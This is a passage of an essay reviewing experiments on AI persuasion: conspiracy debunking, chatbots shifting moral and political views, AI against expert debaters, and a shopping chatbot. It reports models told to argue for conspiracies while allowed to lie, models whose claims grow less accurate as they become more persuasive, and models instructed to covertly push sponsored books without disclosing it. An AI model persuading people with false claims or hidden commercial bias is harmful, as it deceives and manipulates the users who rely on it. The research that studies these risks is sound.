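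Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent. In the first of two main experiments, the fall was 16.8 points greater than in the control group, and 27 per cent of people ended below the midpoint of the scale. The second experiment found a difference of 12.3 points. Belief among people in the first experiment had not recovered when the researchers contacted them again after ten days and two months. The effects look very large in standard deviations, at 1.15 and 0.79, partly because everyone started in the upper half of the scale and their first ratings varied little. The average person still leaned towards believing the theory afterwards.

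In June 2026 *Science* warned readers about the data in the paper it had published. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public dataset. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) posted a correction that September in *Data from*, the paper's accompanying dataset. The correction lowers the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, but the overall reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent and still lasts two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original version.

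### Which part of the conversation mattered

People may have been persuaded because they took the AI for a neutral expert, or because it was patient with them. Boissin and colleagues tested the first possibility in 2025 with nearly 1,000 people, according to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the dialogues worked whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a human.

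In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed the original dialogue one feature at a time, in two experiments with 1,290 and 903 participants.

| Experiment | What people got | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | The original kind of dialogue | 10.9 |
| First | The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | The researchers disclosed that the AI would try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
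| First | The researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | The AI tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | The original kind of dialogue | 14.6 |
| Second | A single message answering the person's reasons | 11.8 |
| Second | A chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. When the AI could use warmth and stories but not evidence, about two-thirds of the effect disappeared, so the reasons it gave probably produced most of the effect in the ordinary dialogues. This bears on Mitchell and Douglas's condition that someone must change her mind because of the reasons she was offered, which is hard to check in any one chat. The other comparisons in the first experiment are less precise and could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points,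 so disclosing the aim may have weakened the effect somewhat.

The single message kept an estimated 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58 to slightly over 100 per cent. Most of the persuasion therefore did not need back-and-forth. But the AI wrote that message after the person had explained her belief, so it was closer to a personal reply than to a broadcast. Costello and colleagues think that people might do as well if they had the same evidence available.

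### The case for being able to answer back

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates compares writing to painting. A painted figure looks alive but doesn't answer questions, and a written speech only repeats itself to a reader who asks what it means. A speaker can explain himself to the person in front of him.

The same argument favours a chatbot over a newspaper article for debunking a conspiracy theory. If the article leaves out the evidence that convinced a particular reader, she can do nothing about it. In a conversation she can bring that evidence up, ask where a figure comes from, change the subject or leave. This supports what Susser and colleagues call competence, because the chatbot helps her think through her own reasons instead of giving her a list of somebody else's.

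People do use these freedoms. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) use transcripts from the 2024 experiment to describe participants who thought the chatbot naive or too trusting of official sources. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Resistance was especially important among those most invested in their theories. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, about 5 per cent of people in the dialogue group left before giving a final rating, compared with under 1 per cent of those who got a single message. They were evidently able to leave, though they may have done so because the dialogue took more effort.

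However, the participants had little power to redirect the conversation. The researchers had fixed the number of rounds and told the model which belief to argue against, so a participant could win a point but could not expect to change the model's conclusion. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates also describes a less respectful way to use knowledge of a listener. He says an expert speaker must learn the different kinds of soul and which speeches persuade each, much as Cambridge Analytica offered to do for campaigns, and this is easier when listeners explain themselves.

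*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the freedom to object may give people little protection. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The model, which was allowed to lie, argued against the theory with some of them and for it with others. It moved average belief substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative and trusted AI more afterwards, so they were apparently poor at telling its accurate claims from its false ones.

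The results favoured the truth in some ways. More people made large changes when the model argued against the theory, and only those conversations had much effect on the practice social media posts people wrote afterwards. Later corrections also reversed the false persuasion. An instruction to give only accurate information made the model much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. But these safeguards depended on the developer or operator setting limits on the model, or on someone correcting it later, rather than on listeners answering back.

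### True reasons can still wrong someone

In the 2024 experiment, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. But in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Mitchell and Douglas argue that a persuader who gives only genuine reasons can still wrong someone by interfering with their autonomy, leading them into a mistake, treating them as less than an equal, harming them, or meddling in what is not the persuader's business.

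In their example of leading someone into a mistake, Daphne knows that a shop has closed unexpectedly but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it is normally open at this hour, that the sign in the window gives these opening hours, and that none of its customers he has met today mentioned a closure. All of this is true and would ordinarily be good evidence. Charles reasons well but reaches a false belief, and a fact-checker who rated each of Daphne's statements separately would find no errors.

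Another of their examples concerns timing and standing. Bertha is pregnant and unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, who barely knows her, presses excellent arguments for one option. Even if the arguments are sound, it isn't Alice's place to press them. By doing so before Bertha has had time to think, she also makes the decision less Bertha's own. A close friend might do the same without offence.

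A chatbot has some standing to give its opinion when a person asks for it, but much less when she asks about a scan date and it starts arguing about whether to continue the pregnancy. Timing matters even when she has asked, because a chatbot can produce a complete case within seconds, before she has formed a view to test against it. Mitchell and Douglas compare giving advice with teaching philosophy, where a teacher should hold back her own opinion at first so that a student can think about the question herself.

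Marin accepts their argument in a reply, *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, but thinks they focus too much on the persuader. Marin thinks the reader caught between the two diet camps should suspend judgement and ask her doctor, who has medical training and knows her history. Online debate does harm by encouraging people to believe they can settle such questions alone.

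This point raises a problem for the conspiracy dialogues. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, the AI made about 26 factual claims in a typical conversation. Few people could check them all, so a participant had to take most of them on trust, much as she may once have trusted the person who told her about the conspiracy. Marin's advice would be too strict if it meant that nobody should learn anything outside their own field, since people reasonably rely on sources with a good record. Moving from near certainty to doubt, as many participants did, is also roughly what Marin recommends. But a record can justify trust only if the person knows about it, and a chatbot that has been right about one topic, such as the moon landings, may still be wrong about another, such as cholesterol.

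### Rational manipulation

A persuader may also leave something out because she thinks that is better for the listener. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who firmly supports abortion rights, discussing the subject with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her view. She avoids mentioning them because she thinks he would be mistaken to count them that way.

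Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions. The persuader wants to convince a listener of a claim. She sincerely thinks the claim is true and justified. She knows of a true piece of evidence that the listener might take to count against the claim. She deliberately withholds it so that it won't mislead him. And he has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it. A persuader who only gives her best arguments the most space, or who runs out of time, does not meet the definition.

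His objections all concern autonomy. Bob didn't agree to a discussion in which Anna withholds facts, and her method works only if he doesn't know about it. She also treats him as unable to weigh a fact, when she could have told him and then argued about it. Anything Bob does because of his new belief is less his own choice. The belief may not last either, because he may drop it and stop trusting Anna if he later learns the facts.

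Breakey is more lenient towards someone writing for the public, because a writer can hardly address every reader's concerns, and details that one reader needs would bore the rest. Suppose the city charges interest on property tax that retired owners defer. The columnist who supports the bus tax doesn't mention this, and most of his forty thousand readers would not care. But the chatbot is talking to a woman who has just said her mother lives on a small pension. If its operator has told it to leave out the interest because the operator thinks the tax is a good idea and the detail might put people off, neither lack of space nor ignorance of her concerns excuses the omission.

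The same omission can therefore be excusable in print but wrong in a chat, even if it changes the same number of minds. This counts against the view that the medium makes no moral difference. But the difference comes from knowing what the listener would want to be told, which conversation usually reveals. A columnist who knew this about a reader and answered her privately by letter would have the same duty to include it. The responsiveness that seemed to make chatbots more respectful than newspapers also gives them more responsibility for what they leave out.

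Breakey excuses people whom everyone expects to be one-sided, such as salespeople and politicians. He also thinks that nobody can expect a science teacher to bring up conspiracy theories. The teacher's excuse might also cover a debunking chatbot that leaves out fabricated evidence, but not one that hides a true and awkward fact, such as an official's lie about a related matter. In the original experiments, the researchers presented the AI as neutral, so participants had no reason to expect a one-sided case. The fact-check cannot show whether the AI gave them one, because it covered only the claims the AI made.

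### A chatbot that argued against whatever people thought

In Breakey's examples, the persuader at least believes what she is arguing for. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot that chose its side by a rule. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Participants discussed four of the acts with the chatbot for five minutes each, speaking aloud and reading its replies. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something neutral instead, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

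The chatbot argued that an act was less immoral than the participant thought if she had rated it above 5, and more immoral if she had rated it below 5. If she had rated it exactly 5, the chatbot picked a side at random. The participants did not know about this rule. They rated the acts again right after each conversation, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of the 47, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed barely changed. Views on how much punishment the acts deserved shifted less consistently.

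Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes after the first day were small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot's rule pushed every rating towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift there anyway when people answer twice. The researchers say further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The result still needs repeating because the experiment had so few participants. It compared these conversations with chats about pets, so it cannot show that a conversation changes moral judgements more than an article would.

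The evidence that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them is indirect, because nobody asked them about it. They liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the neutral one and found it about as convincing, and Teng and colleagues inferred from this that they were unaware of the attempt. But someone can notice that a chatbot keeps disagreeing with her and still enjoy the argument. She could not easily have noticed the rule, though, since she saw only how it applied to her.

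That rule is morally worse than anything Anna did. The chatbot might tell one student that promoting an incompetent relative was quite forgivable and another that it was disgraceful, only because their first ratings differed. No one involved had to believe either claim. The students were free to object throughout, and the chatbot ended every reply with an open question. Such questions would show interest in someone's opinion in an ordinary conversation, but here their purpose was to keep the exchange going for the full five minutes.

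### What a conversation needs in order to respect autonomy

A persuader should disclose its aim. Doing so seems to make an honest persuader little less effective, since telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the conspiracy dialogues. For the same reason, disclosure may protect people poorly, as warnings about microtargeting did in Carrella's experiment. Disclosure is valuable mostly because it lets people consent. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for the bus tax can decide whether she wants that conversation, and has reason to expect a one-sided case.

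The chatbot must also be willing to concede, because an objection is worth little if nothing the person says could change the reply. Simply agreeing would not help someone who believes the moon landings were faked, but if she points out that officials lied about something else, the chatbot can admit it and explain why that doesn't mean the landings were faked. On what Hand would call a settled question, conceding particular points like this may be enough. On the bus tax, where reasonable people disagree, the chatbot must also be willing to give up its conclusion, or it is only pretending to deliberate with her.

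Finally, the chatbot should give her the contrary evidence when she asks for it. It should present the best case against the tax as fully as it presented the case in favour, even if its operator would prefer otherwise. But she cannot ask about interest charges she has never heard of, which is also Breakey's answer to anyone who says that listeners are responsible for their own beliefs. The chatbot should therefore volunteer any fact that bears directly on a worry she has mentioned. For everything else, asking is probably enough, since she would soon stop reading the objections if the chatbot attached every known one to every answer.

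## Experiments comparing AI conversation with written messages and human persuaders

In the conspiracy experiments, a single message that answered someone's own reasons worked almost as well as a full dialogue, which raises the question of what conversation adds. A chatbot can reply to objections, may know something about the person, and usually presents far more material than a leaflet. Experiments on political opinions have partly separated the effects of these advantages, and some have also tested whether skilled human persuaders can be as persuasive as chatbots.

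### Does it help to be able to reply?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a hundred-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular side. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

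Other participants read a fixed 200-word message and could not reply. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41 and 52 per cent, although their figures give about 48 per cent for the first. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

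This is good evidence that a conversation persuades more than a short text, though the short text was about two-thirds as persuasive. It is weaker evidence that the replies caused the difference, because people in the conversations spent about nine minutes on the subject, while 200 words take about a minute to read. To isolate the effect of replying, researchers would have to give some participants a fixed text as long and detailed as a whole conversation.

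Two smaller studies found no clear benefit from interaction. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle's team had GPT-4 argue with 3,681 Americans about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some people read a single message and others had a six-turn conversation. A conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly did about as well as a generic message. The experiments could reliably detect two-point differences, so a gain as large as the one in the British experiments should have been visible. However, the exchanges lasted a few minutes at most, which left less time for the AI to add anything to its first message.

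The same team also tried motivational interviewing, a therapy technique in which the interviewer draws out a person's own doubts instead of supplying arguments. The researchers expected it to work best, because people tend to resist arguments from others. It usually worked worst, and it had no reliable effect on immigration. It was the most conversational method they tried, since it consists almost entirely of responding to what the other person says.

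Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Participants then either read a paragraph on each question or discussed all five on the messaging app Telegram. The writer or conversation partner was either a human or a GPT-4 bot, and participants knew which. The four groups changed between 18.4 and 23.6 per cent of their answers, with no significant differences between them. With only 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for conversation. It also had no group that only answered the questions twice, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

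This evidence suggests that being able to reply adds little persuasive effect in a short exchange. Longer conversations persuade more, but perhaps only because they contain more material. If so, the ten minutes of attention the woman gave the chatbot may have influenced her more than its answer to her worry about her mother.

### What personal information adds

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed at first to show that personal information makes an AI much more persuasive. The researchers had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, and the two exchanged openings, rebuttals and conclusions over ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and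 political affiliation.

When GPT-4 had these facts, participants who debated it had 81.2 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a person. If GPT-4 and people were equally persuasive, the odds of GPT-4 doing better in pairs where one was more persuasive than the other would be 1 to 1. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 did better in 64.4 per cent of those pairs, a figure Salvi and colleagues also report. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than people, and having the facts did not help human debaters.

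The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when it had facts about its opponent than when it didn't. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* in September 2026, after finding a calculation error. They still estimate that the facts raised the odds of persuasion by 48.7 per cent, but the plausible range runs from slightly lowering the odds to more than doubling them. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 beat people because it knew about its opponents or because it argued well.

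The 2025 British experiments were large enough to measure a small benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial rating and written reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included facts such as age and party. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

These results resemble the weak ones for tailored advertisements, but they need a different interpretation, because even without a profile, a user's first reply can give the model a great deal of information about her. The experiments measured what a profile adds to a conversation in which people can already explain themselves. They suggest that a company would gain little persuasive power by buying data about a user before she started typing, but they don't show that knowing what someone is worried about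 is useless.

### Facts worked better than sympathetic techniques

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective was to focus on facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to use deep canvassing or to present a position in terms of the listener's own values (moral reframing) were less effective than the simple instruction. Across the instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

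This is almost the reverse of Kalla and Broockman's doorstep experiment on immigration, where only the conversations with stories had a measurable effect. The volunteers were mostly trying to reduce prejudice, though, while the models argued about policy. A volunteer can also remember only so many facts. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI may be bad at these techniques. Their result is weak evidence about whether human canvassers should stop telling stories.

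Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested how much facts matter in real election campaigns. They randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading presidential candidates or, in Canada, one of the two main party leaders. The table compares people whose AI supported each candidate with people whose AI supported the rival.

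| Election | AI's candidate | Increase in share who would vote for that candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| US, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures overstate what one conversation achieves, because they compare people whom the AI pushed in opposite directions. In Canada, for example, support for Carney rose by 5.0 points among people who talked to the AI supporting him. Participants also reported how they would vote if the election were that day, and they may have voted differently. Even so, Lin and colleagues found larger effects on candidate preference than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

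When the researchers told the Canadian AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gain in support for Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. But the same instruction made no clear difference to support for Carney or for either Polish candidate, so these experiments give weaker evidence than the British ones that facts make the AI persuasive. In Poland, telling the AI not to personalise its arguments also made no clear difference to vote choice.

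### AI against debaters and canvassers

If people are persuaded largely by information, a chatbot should have an advantage over a human because it can produce information faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants typed back and forth with an AI or a human about one of ten British policies, usually for about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them which it was. The researchers instructed the AI models to persuade by providing information.

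To find skilled human persuaders, the researchers held an online persuasion tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them. From a UK fundraising firm, they recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best tournament players, debaters and canvassers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

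| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament players | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50 per cent more claims, but their effect on opinion rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. No individual debater or member of the public reliably outperformed the average AI conversation. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various human groups.

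The researchers then made the AI write at roughly human length and speed. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI had written 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven.

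Conversations with the slower AI had almost as many turns, so it could still respond to what people said. The main difference was that it could say less each time. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Once Hackenburg and colleagues took the number of claims into account, they found no reliable difference between AI and people.

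Volume may not be the whole explanation. The researchers changed the length and speed of the replies together, so they can't say how much each mattered. The slower AI also kept roughly 70 per cent of its effect while making only a third as many claims. In a separate set of debates, Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it did at least as well as its human opponents while writing less than they did. An AI seems able to match most people without saying more than they do, but to need the extra volume to beat the best of them.

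### Donations, and how long the effects lasted

People may concede an argument about policy because they lose nothing by doing so. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

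Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger amounts from those who did. Actual donations are more convincing evidence than a change on a rating scale, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than setting up a monthly payment. The canvassers also had to persuade people by typing, so people couldn't hear or see them.

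Participants rated the AI as both more empathetic and more informative than the canvassers. This makes it harder to treat facts and warmth as rival explanations, since people may have taken a full and relevant answer as a sign that someone cared. They may also have rated the AI highly on everything because the conversation had convinced them.

In September 2026 the researchers asked participants from all four experiments to answer again. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, five to ten months after first taking part, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how people divided a new £1 bonus.

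Most of the persuasion had therefore worn off within a year, though a quarter of an hour of typing with a stranger still had some effect. For an election, lasting until the vote matters more than lasting permanently. The 2025 experiments suggest that over a third of the effect can last a month, so a conversation in October could influence a vote in November even if the voter returns to her old opinion by the following summer.

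### People could not tell which claims were false

A persuader that relies on facts could leave people better informed if the facts are true. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the most persuasive instruction, reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 per cent to 62 per cent.

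Training for persuasion caused a similar but smaller loss of accuracy. The researchers built a scoring model that predicted how far each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, an AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made freely available models noticeably more persuasive and slightly less accurate. It also made a small model that can run on a laptop as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The procedure doesn't check whether a reply is true, and it favors good reasons only when they are predicted to persuade.

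The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive methods would produce 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. That is about seven false claims, compared with about one in their average conversation. The number probably rises because a model instructed to supply more facts runs out of true ones. The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better.

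The 2026 experiments suggest that listeners are poor at noticing when a persuader makes inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up" and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, but participants had almost no way of knowing which kind they were talking to.

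By Mitchell and Douglas's standard, seven of those roughly 22 claims would give the listener no reason. If the woman in the bus-tax example had such a conversation, she could wrongly believe that good reasons had persuaded her, without having been careless. Whether the exchange was rational persuasion would then depend almost entirely on the developer and the operator. Whether a careless column was rational persuasion would likewise depend on the columnist and his editor, but some of his readers know the subject and can write in.

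AI may also make more inaccurate claims for one side than the other. According to the *Peer Review File* for the election experiments, the AI supporting Trump made more false statements than the one supporting Harris. Nature Asia (2025) quotes the communication researchers Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that this can happen even when models are explicitly instructed to be truthful, because of imbalances in what they "know".

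### A flood of claims instead of a confidant

Many objections to private AI conversation compare the chatbot to a confidant who knows a person's weak points and whom the person trusts too much to question. These experiments give that comparison little support. Personal information added very little, and a method that relied on encouraging people to talk did poorly. The chatbot's clearest advantage over skilled human persuaders came from saying more. In a first conversation, at least, it seems to persuade more by supplying arguments and information than by gaining the kind of trust Miss Allcard had in her priest.

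That weakens the argument that intimacy makes AI influence different in kind from broadcasting, but doesn't refute it, because everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from friends or one's own doctor can be unusually effective, and that the AI might not beat people the listener already trusts. For the same reason, the experiments can't show how persuasive a chatbot becomes after someone has relied on it for a year.

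Whether persuading people with information is more respectful than exploiting their trust depends on why additional claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations but cannot separate them with their data. Each claim may add a little weight to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

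The chatbot has persuaded the woman rationally if she supports the bus tax because she has weighed many true points in its favour, or because one of them answered her real concern. But if she was swayed by how many points there seemed to be, rather than by their content, a list of bad ones might have worked as well. There is a little evidence against this second explanation. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. But so little of either effect remained that the comparison is imprecise.

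Even true claims can be too numerous to answer. At two minutes per claim, the woman would need well over an hour to check the 37 claims from a conversation that took about a quarter of an hour. A neighbour who opposes the tax could reply to the columnist's four or five points, but he would struggle with 37, especially since he hasn't seen them and she will remember only some. The chatbot will answer any question she asks, but each answer may contain half a dozen more claims that she has no time to question.

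Broadcasters can also overwhelm people with claims, and a campaign book may contain thousands, far more than any chat. But everyone gets the same book, so one hostile reviewer can check it for all its readers. In private conversations, each user hears her own set of claims, and nobody else's checking covers quite the same ones. Volume alone therefore makes conversation different from broadcast only in degree. It becomes a more serious moral problem when combined with privacy, because then neither the listener nor anyone else is in a position to examine the case she has heard. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A long, one-sided answer can fail that standard even when every sentence in it is true.

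### Paid conversations with strangers

All these experiments relied on volunteers, and in most the volunteers were paid to discuss a subject they hadn't chosen. In the 2025 experiments, people could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so they weren't continuing just for the money. But people who sign up for online surveys and agree to discuss child benefit with a chatbot may be unusually open to argument. One referee for the election experiments made this objection and added that real campaigns compete with distraction and cynicism.

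The comparisons are probably more reliable than the absolute effects, because if survey participants are easier to persuade than other people, that should inflate the results for both the debaters and the AI. However, the format may have favoured the AI. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or start typing before the other person had replied, as they could in an ordinary text conversation. The results also do not cover speech, where a person takes less time to compose an answer and an AI cannot deliver 300 words in a second.

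The experimenters also told the models which side to take, so the results show what AI can do for someone who wants to persuade, not what happens when people ask an ordinary chatbot about politics. To reproduce the effects, a campaign would have to get voters to spend 14 minutes exchanging messages with its chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues think this would be hard outside a paid survey, and that how many people a persuader reaches may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

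## Sponsored books in a shopping chatbot

A campaign may struggle to get voters to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot, but shoppers already go to chatbots for help and say what they are looking for. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), two of whom also worked on the GPT-4 debates, tested what happens when a shopping chatbot favours some products over others. Their experiment separates advertising by placement, where a product gets a prominent position in a list, from advertising by conversation, where the chatbot argues for it.

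### Five ways to sell the same books

In January and February 2026, researchers had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, expecting to receive it later. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books on display to treat as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the rest, and people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20 per cent of the time.

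One group used an ordinary search page with unlabelled sponsored books at the top. Everyone else typed requests to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. In the chat-placement version, the sponsored book came first, but every book kept its original catalogue description. In the persuasion version, the model wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products" and never mention sponsorship. The labelled version kept the nudging, but the researchers warned people about it and put a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. In the concealed version, the model also had to avoid raising suspicion and keep its descriptions similar in length.

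Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any bias and which books it favoured. They chose between keeping their book and taking $1, and chose again after the researchers told them which books were sponsored.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Noticed any bias (%) | Detection score (%) | Kept the book, before and after being told (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 33.1, then 31.8 |
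| Chat placement | 26.8 | 10.7 | 3.6 | 30.3, then 27.0 |
| Persuasion | 61.2 | 22.3 | 17.9 | 37.6, then 32.4 |
| Persuasion, labelled | 55.5 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 38.8, then 33.8 |
| Persuasion, concealed | 40.7 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 38.2, then 33.0 |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as favoured that were actually sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

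### The chat window changed little

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 4.4 percentage points higher with a chatbot than with a search page, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the model to argue for those books raised the share by another 34.4 points. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no reliable differences between them.

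The models almost always praised sponsored books in superlatives or emotional language, and rarely praised the others that way. They also connected sponsored books with the person's stated tastes much more often, and wrote 67 more words about each on average. The other books often got a caveat or a flat one-line summary. Provably false claims were rare. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had played down the alternatives, and this mattered more than how lavishly it praised the sponsored one. But the researchers didn't vary these tactics separately, so they can't be sure which ones changed people's choices.

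The experiment did not include a search page with the same slanted descriptions, which would have been a useful comparison. Calling a thriller a masterpiece might work just as well on such a page, but telling someone that it resembles a novel she loved works only if she has mentioned the novel. The results therefore show that advocacy mattered far more than the chat interface, but not how much its effect depended on conversation.

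Concealment made the model less persuasive, probably because it had to describe the other books more fairly to avoid suspicion. Sponsored books still got nearly twice the share they got on the search page, and people who used the concealed version were not reliably more likely to notice bias than people who used search. In both the persuasion and concealed versions, the researchers told the models that participants had consented to deception, so the results don't show how readily the models would deceive ordinary shoppers.

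### Advertisers and advisers

People expect an advertiser to favor the seller, but they trust an adviser to serve the person asking. When a publisher calls its own thriller impossible to put down, readers discount the claim because the publisher would praise the book whether or not it was good. The same words from a well-read friend are some evidence that the book is good. In the persuasion version, people asked for advice and got advertising that looked like advice, so they had no reason to discount it.

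There is a little evidence that people worry about this. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which the most common concern about advertising in chatbot answers was trust and objectivity.

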